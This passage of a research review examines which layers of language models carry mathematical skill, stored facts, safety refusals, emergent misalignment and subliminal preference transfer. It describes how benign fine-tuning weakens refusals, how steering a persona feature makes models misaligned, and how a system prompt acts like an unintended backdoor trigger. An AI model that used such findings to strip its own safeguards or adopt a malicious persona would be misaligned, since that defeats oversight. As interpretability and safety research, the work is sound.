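The same layers can also remain important when a model improves. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared the base models of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with three other versions of each, which had received instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, or training on a stronger model's answers. They set all the attention and MLP weights in one layer to zero, so that the layer added nothing to the residual stream, then tested the model on mathematics problems. They repeated this for every layer.

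Removing layer 23 reduced accuracy the most in Qwen, and removing layer 15 or 18 reduced it the most in Llama, with falls of 60% to 80%. The same layers mattered most in the base models, after each kind of training, and at every level of difficulty. Accuracy on general knowledge questions did not depend on single layers in this way, falling by at most 10% to 30% whichever layer was removed.

A layer can look important for mathematics because the model needs it for everything. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or the first two layers from Llama, left the models unable to write coherent text. Layer 23 is different because Qwen still wrote fluently without it. Nepal and colleagues suggest that the critical layers relate different types of token, such as numbers and operators, to one another. They found that the way tokens cluster changed most around these layers, but they consider this preliminary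 because they used one long prompt per task.

The ablations suggest that training made the models better at mathematics without changing which layers they rely on for it. They do not show where the improvement came from, because removing layer 23 would do similar damage whether training had improved the layer itself or changed what earlier layers send to it. Transplanting the trained layer 23 into the base model would help to distinguish these explanations.

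### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers faced a similar problem earlier, when they tried to change facts stored in language models. They often located a fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the method adds noise to the tokens that name the subject. In one model this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the original activations a few layers at a time shows which layers bring the answer back. The editing method ROME then changes one MLP matrix to make the model give a different answer. Its developers chose which layer to edit partly from tracing results averaged over many facts.

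*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicted successful edits for individual facts. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

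Those percentages partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last and so left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

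They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that could store the fact, even if tracing finds the fact in other layers.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same for truthfulness. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-weight model, and made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. The same edit did little at random heads, which seemed to confirm that the choice of heads mattered. Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen 16, and about as well as training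 all the heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough alone, none of which had scored well on the probes.

Tracing and editing sometimes agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success ranked the layers almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked in many later layers where tracing effects were weak. Localisation may be more useful for removing abilities than for rewriting facts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling the attention heads it located removed specific abilities.

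These results limit what we can conclude from the LoRA experiments. If a model learns mathematics well when only its middle layers are trained, those layers are enough to learn it, but the same ability may come to depend on other layers when all of them are trained.

### Why change and importance differ

One likely reason for the mismatch is that fine-tuning reuses abilities the model already has. Li and colleagues cite work on entity tracking (keeping track of who or what has which property), where fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. The mathematics ablations fit this explanation. A small change that makes the model use an existing mechanism more often could greatly alter its behaviour, while the layers that the behaviour most depends on hardly change.

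Another likely reason for the mismatch is that changes in earlier layers carry over into later ones, where they affect both CKA and attention patterns. This probably explains part of the late peak that Li and colleagues found, although Billa's equal-step control shows that the size of each layer's updates can also matter. It cannot explain the mismatch in the OLMo2 models or in Harada and colleagues' 1,070 models, because those studies measured changes in the weights themselves.

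For weights, the better explanation is that large changes can have little effect if the behaviour is not very sensitive to them. Unlike the size of the change, the gradient version of weight patching accounts for this sensitivity.

How much an edit appears to matter also depends on which behaviour the researchers measure. Most of these studies measured accuracy on benchmarks. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning mainly alters the style of a model's answers, which hardly shows up in accuracy on mathematics problems. Some of the large changes in late layers may therefore affect tone or format without improving accuracy. An auditor looking for flattery would care about those changes, so the finding that middle layers matter most for benchmark scores may not apply to dispositions.

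## Which layers does safety training change?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so researchers can compare models with and without this behaviour. To refuse reliably, a model must recognise that a request is harmful and then refuse it for that reason. These two steps could happen in different layers, and safety training might change one much more than the other.

### Recognition and refusal

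Models can refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, gave harmful requests to three models that had received only pretraining. Mistral-7B refused 16% of them, Qwen2.5-7B 35% and Llama-3-8B 48%. Safety training may therefore mostly strengthen an existing tendency to refuse.

Models that recognise a sensitive request can still respond to it in different ways. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of four models' Chinese-language answers to politically sensitive questions. In all four, a probe detected political sensitivity with at least 93% accuracy. Yet 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers contained propaganda, while 88% of GLM-4-9B's were accurate.

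The search for the layers that recognise harmful prompts goes back to 2024, when Shen Li, Yao and colleagues proposed that a few neighbouring layers in the middle of a model act as "safety layers". Their method first compares the activations of pairs of prompts at each layer. In early layers, a harmful and a harmless prompt are about as similar as two harmless ones, but in the middle layers they become less similar. The method then scales the weights of the candidate layers up or down and counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model refuses. The safety layers are those whose scaling changes this count the most.

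Other papers have reproduced the results of the first stage more successfully than those of the second. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeated the comparison of prompt pairs and found the same gap in several models. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, also found the gap with ten different sets of prompts. But they could not reproduce the second stage's refusal counts, or identify a unique set of layers with three sets of prompts.

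The gap is weak evidence about safety training. In the 2025 replication, the harmful prompts came from jailbreak attacks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and the harmless ones from an ordinary instruction dataset, so the two differ in style as well as harmfulness. Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that models already represent harmful and harmless prompts differently before safety training.

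*HARC* (2026) compares recognition and refusal more directly, by finding a direction in the residual stream for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and differ most in layers 20 to 28. This suggests that the model represents harmfulness and refusal similarly at mid-depth, then separates them. Earlier work measured the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction after it, so recognition and refusal may also happen at different tokens.

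### An attention head that starts a refusal

Frank looked for the components that connect recognition to refusal. Researchers often rank attention heads by direct contribution, which is how much a head's own output raises the logits of refusal words relative to those of an ordinary answer. This measure leaves out any effect a head has through later heads. Suppose a head adds 0.01 to the refusal score and also causes five later heads to add 0.2 each. Its direct contribution is about 1% of the total of 1.01, but the other 1.0 also depends on it.

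A head in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B works partly like this. Its direct contribution was below 1% and ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads. Frank swapped the activations of ten candidate heads between sensitive prompts and closely matched harmless ones. Of the ten, this head had the largest combined effect across the two directions, although each effect was small, at 1.1% and 0.3% of the difference between the prompts. When Frank disabled it, five of the six later heads tested contributed less to refusal.

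The signal that the topic is sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16, just before this head, and the heads that amplify refusal come later. Frank found the same order in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, where the corresponding heads are in layer 13. Recognition therefore happens in earlier layers than refusal in these models, but refusal can start only a layer or two later.

The head does not control refusal on its own. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the corresponding head left 32 of 33 refusals in place, and only interventions on heads across several layers reduced refusals substantially. Much of the Qwen evidence also concerns political censorship rather than harmful requests in general. Because Frank studied finished models, the experiments do not show whether safety training changed these heads or only led the model to use them.

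### Moving safety-trained weights into another model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested which weights carry the effect of safety training. They compared two safety-trained models with counterparts that lacked the training. As in the weight patching described earlier, they copied some of the safety-trained weights into each counterpart and counted how many refusals came back.

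Their largest test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer model, and a version of it safety-trained on about 15,000 examples. They selected 100 harmful requests that the original answered and the safety-trained version refused, and 100 harmless requests to check for mistaken refusals.

| Weights moved | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
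| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Attention and MLPs, first half | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLPs, second half | 44 | 7 |
| Attention and MLPs, first, middle or last five layers | 8 each | 0 each |
| MLPs, layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |

Moving the MLPs clearly carried over more of the refusals than moving attention did. But the MLPs hold about seven times as many weights in a model of this design, so moving them transfers much more of what training changed. A fairer comparison would transfer an equal amount of change from each. Zong and colleagues chose harmless prompts on which the safety training was likely to cause mistakes, so the 33 mistaken refusals do not mean that the model would refuse a third of ordinary requests.

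They then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added the blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that restored the most refusals. They ran this search on both pairs of models with three smaller sets of requests, and all six searches chose layers 8 to 11 first. Chance would rarely produce such a consistent result, but the margins were very small. In four searches, layers 8 to 11 restored just one more refusal than the next block, and in the other two they tied with other blocks and the number of other safe answers decided the order. On the 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals, against 11 for layers 20 to 23.

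No single block was close to sufficient. On the 100 requests, after the first block, the search added layers 16 to 19 and then 20 to 23, which brought refusals to 42. Six of the seven blocks restored 64 refusals, and adding the last one reduced this to 61. The effects were not additive within a block either. On all three smaller sets, moving layers 8 and 9 together restored fewer refusals than moving layer 8 alone.

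The second pair was based on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Moving all the MLPs restored 21, 4 and 17 refusals on three sets of 30 requests, while no single block restored more than two. The best block of MLPs matched the one in the DeepSeek pair, but the pattern across the two halves of the network was reversed. Moving the first half restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals, and moving the second half restored 0, 2 and 0. The safety-trained Llama started from the instruct version of the model. If its counterpart was the plain version, as its name suggests, some of the difference between them came from ordinary instruction tuning.

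### Comparing change on harmful and harmless inputs

Weight transplants test what the changed weights do, but they are slow because the researchers have to generate and check answers for every combination. A cheaper method is to compare activations on two kinds of input. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, calculated this ratio at each layer ℓ:

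r_ℓ = (1 − CKA_ℓ on harmful inputs) / (1 − CKA_ℓ on harmless inputs)

Each CKA score compares the model before and after fine-tuning. A ratio of 1 means the layer changed equally on both kinds of input, and a ratio of 2 means it changed twice as much on harmful inputs. Some made-up numbers show how the ratio differs from the amount of change alone.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
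| Change on harmful inputs | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Change on harmless inputs | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Ratio | 3 | 2 | 0.91 |

The late layer changed most on harmful inputs, but it changed even more on harmless ones, so most of its change probably has nothing to do with safety. A new answer format, for example, would affect both kinds of input, as would the build-up of changes along the residual stream, which helps to produce the rising profiles that Billa found. Dividing the change on harmful inputs by the change on harmless ones largely removes such shared effects and points to the middle layer. The ratio is unreliable when both changes are close to zero, as in the early layer, where it is highest but could easily be noise.

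Zhu and colleagues used the ratio to study how safety weakens during further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had already had safety training, on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. Both models then fulfilled roughly twice as many harmful requests as before. In the 3B model, the ratio was highest in layers 20 to 26 of 36, peaking at 2.27 in layer 23. In the 7B model, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 of 28, then dropped to between 0.70 and 0.91 in layers 21 to 27. The layers where safety weakens may not be the ones that safety training originally changed.

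Probes suggested that fine-tuning removed the models' refusal of harmful requests but not their ability to recognise them. After fine-tuning, one probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. However, the second probe failed at every layer, so this result does not show where the change occurred. The better evidence for these layers is that the same kind of probe worked there before fine-tuning.

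An intervention gives stronger support for the location in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on moving activations in layers 15 to 19 along the direction that separates refusing from complying. This restored the model's original level of safety. Extending the penalty to layers with a ratio below 1 made safety worse. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 was not enough because activations in later layers still moved along that direction. Safety recovered only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32.

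The ratio can also miss important changes because CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing the inputs. If fine-tuning moved the activations for every harmful prompt by the same amount away from refusal, the score would not change. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured movement along the refusal direction separately. In the 7B model, all five layers moved away from refusal, while in the 3B model some layers moved towards it and others away. The same training did not reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

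### Sensitive layers and safety features

Research on filtering training data uses a different test. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, wanted to remove harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety during fine-tuning. To decide which layer's activations to use for spotting them, they made each layer's weights 10% or 20% larger, then smaller by the same amount, and counted refusals on harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. With α as the size of the change, a layer's score is

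k = (refusals with larger weights − refusals with smaller weights) / α

If a 10% increase gives 60 refusals and a 10% decrease gives 40, the score is 20/0.1 = 200. Layer 13 scored highest in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 18 scored highest in Qwen2.5-7B. However, the search started at layer 11 because the researchers assumed, based on earlier work, that the first layers have no role in safety.

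Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, ran a similar test on every layer, using 36,000 harmful requests in 18 languages. Layer 8 stood out in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 9 in Llama 3 8B. The earlier search had left out both layers. The results also varied by language. In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 12 to 14 were especially sensitive for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. The new test also did not account for whether larger weights made the model more or less safe, so the wider search and new prompts may not fully explain why its results differ from the earlier ones.

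Li, Song and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine the features that harmful requests activated at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 3, these features mostly reflected individual words and local meaning, such as lying or spying. Layer 7 had features for concrete dangers such as making bombs, layer 11 for deception and illicit requests, and layer 15 for broader categories such as illegal activity and abuse. Recognition of harmful requests may therefore develop over many layers.

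*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, features separated safe from unsafe responses best in layers 15 to 23 and hardly at all in layers 0 to 6. The researchers then used features from a single layer to set the starting point for LoRA safety training. Features from layer 20 gave 96.2% safe answers and those from layer 5 gave 95.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary LoRA. Layer 5 was thus almost as good as layer 20 for setting the starting point, even though its features barely separated safe from unsafe responses.

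### Do the studies agree on depth?

The table gives the relative depth of each result. Some papers may count layers from 0 and others from 1, so the positions could be off by one layer.

| Model | Evidence | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scaling test, harmful requests in 18 languages | 8 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best block of MLPs to move | 8–11 | 0.25–0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmfulness and refusal directions most alike | 12 | 0.38 |
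| Llama 3.1 8B | Scaling test, mistakenly refused prompts | 13 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Best block of MLPs to move | 8–11 | 0.29–0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Head that starts refusal | 17 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful-to-harmless ratio | 15–19 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Scaling test, mistakenly refused prompts | 18 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful-to-harmless ratio | 20–26 | 0.56–0.72 |
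| Gemma-2-2B | SAE features separate responses best | 15–23 | 0.58–0.88 |

In most of the studies, safety-related signals are strongest near the middle of the network, and in none are they strongest in the first few layers. But the results range from a quarter of the way through the network to well past three quarters, so they differ widely even when depth is measured relative to the network's total number of layers. The signals peak earlier in Llama than in most of the Qwen results, even when researchers used the same scaling test, so the location seems to depend partly on the model.

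The answer also depends on the measure. The ratio and the scaling test agree well on Qwen2.5-7B, but in the DeepSeek model, which has the same number of layers, the best block of weights to move is much earlier. These results could be compatible, since changing a weight in layer 8 may affect activations most clearly several layers later. The next two blocks in Zong and colleagues' search, layers 16 to 23, also overlap with the layers identified using the ratio.

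Li, Su and colleagues measured how much the choice of prompts affects which weights or neurons are identified as most important for safety. They used ten sets of prompts and divided the number of components identified with every set by the number identified with at least one. For most methods and models, this overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. The measure is strict, because a component must be identified with all ten sets to count as shared. For a method that selects neurons, the overlap fell from around 0.5 or 0.6 to between 0.14 and 0.19 once they excluded neurons that were also important for harmless prompts, which suggests that much of the original overlap was not specific to safety.

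Yu and colleagues looked for small groups of MLP neurons, less than 1% of the total, that could produce refusals with all other MLP neurons switched off. Separate searches of the same model checkpoint found groups that worked equally well but overlapped by only 26% on average. The search did not require the groups to answer harmless questions, so some may refuse everything. Still, the result suggests that several different sets of neurons can produce refusals.

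Yu and colleagues also followed one such group through the early part of safety training in Llama-3-8B, starting each search from the group found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints was 98% at first and 78% after 20 checkpoints. Training may have gradually changed which neurons produce refusals, but the search itself may have caused some of the drift. Repeating the search from the same starting group on an unchanged model would show how much drift the search causes.

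## Where do traits acquired from narrow training data sit?

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can change a model's general behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws. On questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

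In the same year, Cloud and colleagues found an effect called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved an animal such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then often named that animal as its favourite.

In both cases, reading the training data would give an auditor little warning of the disposition it produces, so the auditor would have to find the disposition in the model itself.

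### Removing a persona from activations and from gradients

Emergent misalignment may reuse something the model already has, such as a representation of a reckless or malicious speaker. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference between the two residual streams reflects only how the model represents the speaker.

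Nadaf collected these differences for many answers and kept the four directions that accounted for most of them. Nadaf calls the space they span a persona subspace. Subspaces from four subject areas, including code and sports, overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful data while removing the persona subspace from the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30. With P as the projection onto the subspace, every pass through the model replaced the stream h with

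h − P·h

In a separate experiment, Nadaf applied the same projection to the gradients of the matrices that write to the stream, so that training changes to these matrices could not write directly along the persona subspace. A second model judged the answers to unrelated questions, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent.

| What Nadaf removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Without the removal |
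|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace, from activations | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Random subspace, from activations | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace, from weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% |

Adding the subspace to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning at all, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned.

A stream with only two numbers, p for persona and q for something else, shows how activations and gradients can give such different results. Suppose layer 2 has always added 2q to p, and fine-tuning changes layer 1 so that it adds 0.2 to q. After layer 2, p is higher by 0.4, although no weight has changed in a way that writes to p. Forbidding such changes would make no difference, because fine-tuning made none, but setting p to zero after layer 2 would remove the whole effect.

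An auditor who searched the weight change for known persona directions could find almost nothing. In three published misaligned models, only 0.3% of the weight change wrote along the persona subspace, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a similar result in Qwen2.5-32B. It measures the share of the weight change in layers 49 to 53 that writes along a single misalignment direction, as a multiple of the share expected by chance. With a direction taken from the answers of misaligned models, the ratio was 3.7 after LoRA training on insecure code and 1.7 after training on secure code. With a direction built from the original model, it stayed between 1.0 and 1.5 in every case. The weights therefore showed a signature only when examples of the misbehaviour were already available.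 That signature was small, since 3.7 times chance in a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions is about 0.07% of the squared change.

Weight changes may still be informative in other directions. Nadaf found that the three published models' updates were concentrated roughly a hundredfold in a set of directions they shared. But blocking updates along those directions during training reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

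The contrast between activations and gradients is less clean than it looks in the table, because Nadaf trained seven types of matrix in the activation experiment but only the two that write to the stream in the gradient experiment. Removing the subspace from activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0. The removal may therefore have prevented misalignment only because the model could no longer play any harmful character. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model as it answered, misalignment fell by only 36%. The finished trait may have other routes to the output, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

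### Middle layers or late ones?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to see which features emergent misalignment changes. They trained two versions of each of four models, one on subtly harmful advice and the other on sound advice in the same field, so that changes caused by the subject itself would cancel out. For each feature i they calculated

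Δᵢ = mean activation in the harmful version − mean activation in the sound version

Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while features for refusing requests, responding to a crisis and being an assistant became less active. This pattern was clearest in the middle of the examined layers. Earlier layers mostly showed changes in features for the structure of the prompt, and later layers in features for the structure of the output.

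| Model | Total layers | Layers examined | Clearest layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 7, 11, 15 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 11, 15 | 15 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 9, 20 | 20 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 31, 40 | 31 | 0.50 |

Vetter and colleagues examined only two or three layers per model, and none in the last third of any network, so their results cannot rule out an equally clear pattern near the output.

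Vetter and colleagues also added individual features to the activations of the sound versions. About 20% of the features they selected made the model misaligned. Adding one Gemma 3 feature, which responds to requests for an "evil" assistant, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. All the effective features were in the clearest layers, but that is also where they did most of their steering.

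How much a feature had changed did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. Among the features that had changed most, those chosen because their descriptions sounded relevant affected behaviour much more than those chosen at random. The mismatch between change and causal importance therefore appears in individual features as well as in whole layers.

Evidence from attention heads also suggests that these traits sit in the middle of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the residual stream at layer 23 moved in a misaligned direction.

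Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three models. Even one shared head would be very unlikely if each top five were chosen at random from the 368 heads tested. Haseeb and Tahir then had each model generate answers with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by those from the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
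|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These results come from nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The search covered only attention heads before layer 23, so MLPs and later heads may matter as much. The results also do not show that training changed these heads themselves, because their inputs had changed too.

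Drake and Eberstadt found a later location. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code moved activations towards misalignment most in layers 49 to 53 (relative depths of about 0.77 to 0.83). Their measure, unlike Haseeb and Tahir's cosine similarity, depends on the size of the activations, so the late peak may partly reflect build-up along the residual stream. Training on secure code produced no such peak, so build-up cannot be the whole explanation.

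A change to a single layer can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, put a rank-1 LoRA on one MLP matrix in layer 24 of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A rank-1 update consists of two vectors, a and b, and changes the matrix's output for an input x by

(a · x) b

The rank-1 update always adds the same vector, b, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. Even so, the model became broadly misaligned. Soligo and colleagues later took a misalignment direction from a rank-1 fine-tune and showed that removing it also reduced misalignment in models trained on other data.

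Turner and colleagues chose layer 24 in advance, so their result shows that this layer can hold the change, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would put it there. The same limit applies to the edited facts that Hase and colleagues studied.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The same data can misalign a model under LoRA but hardly affect it under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the table, each figure for code combines four training runs, while each medical figure comes from one.

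| Training data | LoRA, misaligned answers | Full fine-tuning, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

In models fine-tuned with LoRA, misalignment from training on insecure code fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The higher-rank models also tended to write more insecure code, so they had not simply learned less. But one of five LoRA runs at rank 32 produced almost no misalignment, and models with 7 and 14 billion weights stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

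Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update is too constrained to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so making more use of the existing persona is an easy way to reduce the training error. Full fine-tuning can build the separate mechanism without relying on the persona. As evidence, they found that pushing the original model's activations towards the persona reduced its error on insecure code, but doing the same after full fine-tuning made almost no difference. Giving bad medical advice may be so close to general misalignment that a model learns both under either method.

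The weight changes also differ in structure. When Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt the fully fine-tuned medical model from the largest components of its weight change, misalignment returned gradually as they added components, so the trait was spread over many directions. By contrast, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with one direction in one layer. An auditor therefore cannot assume that models with similar behaviour have similar weight changes.

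Attempts to block the persona can also increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt continually pushed the model's activations away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. This raised misalignment from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-weight model, and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight one. They think training compensated for the push by moving the model further towards the persona. Nadaf's method removes the persona component instead of subtracting a fixed amount, so training can't offset it by making the component larger. This may be why it reduced misalignment.

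### Subliminal learning and the steered layers

A teacher's preference seems to pass to its student mainly as a single direction in the residual stream. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations on average. Fine-tuning the student on numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost no preference.

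The instruction affects the teacher at many layers, so this experiment does not reveal what determines the depth of the student's change. In April 2026, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, tested this by controlling where the teacher's preference came from. They replaced the instruction with a steering vector, a fixed vector v added to the residual stream:

1. Train v so that adding it makes the model say a chosen word or phrase, such as "owl".
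2. Add v to the teacher's stream in a chosen block of layers while it writes lists of numbers.
3. Keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers.
4. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of them, with LoRA in every layer.

At each layer ℓ, they then compared the average shift in the student's activations with the vector:

s_ℓ = cos(average of (h_after − h_before), v)

The score was highest around the layers where the teacher was steered. When the steering started at a later layer, the student's score also peaked later. This happened in all four models, with five starting points for each. Subtracting the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it generally moved the student in the opposite direction.

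The student therefore copied the teacher's preference and, in part, the depth at which it had entered the teacher. A preference for owls could peak in early or late layers of the same model, depending on how the training data was produced, so there is no fixed layer where an auditor could check for it. However, the score measures activations, so it does not show which of the student's weights produced the shift.

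Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, came closer to locating the responsible weights. They gave the teachers an instruction instead of a steering vector, and switched parts of the student's LoRA on and off while it answered. Most of the preference remained when they kept only the MLP updates in the first half of the layers and applied them only at the model's name, "Qwen", in its standard system prompt. With those updates off and all the others on, the preference almost disappeared.

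The two results are compatible, because an early MLP's output can shift activations in later layers. Nief and colleagues also copied the outputs of the early MLPs into a model without the LoRA. This recreated the preference when they copied the outputs at many earlier positions in the prompt, but not at the last token before the answer. Attention in later layers therefore seems to carry the information to that last token, where the model produces its answer.

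The trait is thus located at a position in the text as well as in a layer. In one group of students trained with the standard system prompt, 50.4% of answers named the wolf when that prompt was present, compared with 12.9% when it was missing. The prompt works somewhat like a backdoor's trigger, although nobody intended it as one.

### Does subliminal learning need LoRA?

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning a LoRA artefact because, in their experiments, the transferred preference was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The best rank ranged from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models, and reported that the effect requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

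Morgulis and Hewitt got different results with steered teachers. The teachers' preference passed to students under full fine-tuning, and also under plain gradient descent, which doesn't scale updates as Adam does. But steering produces a stronger signal than an instruction does, so these experiments don't show whether ordinary subliminal learning needs LoRA.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) largely settles this. Feng and colleagues first reproduced the peak at intermediate ranks by using the same learning rate for every rank, as Nief and colleagues had done. But low ranks need larger learning rates, and when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and the preference was strongest at rank 1. A rank-1 student trained on 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher named the cat 87% of the time, compared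 with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

With 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, as did every LoRA rank tested. More training steps alone did not have the same effect. High-rank students trained on 10,000 examples 40 times still had weaker preferences than students trained on 25,800 examples twice. Plain gradient descent also transferred the preference when the dataset was large enough.

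Subliminal learning therefore does not need LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier with the small datasets that most studies use. Feng and colleagues think this is because LoRA limits how freely a model can fit its data, which favours simple solutions. They suggest that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. In line with this, a rank-256 student trained with a penalty on large weight changes acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student trained without one.

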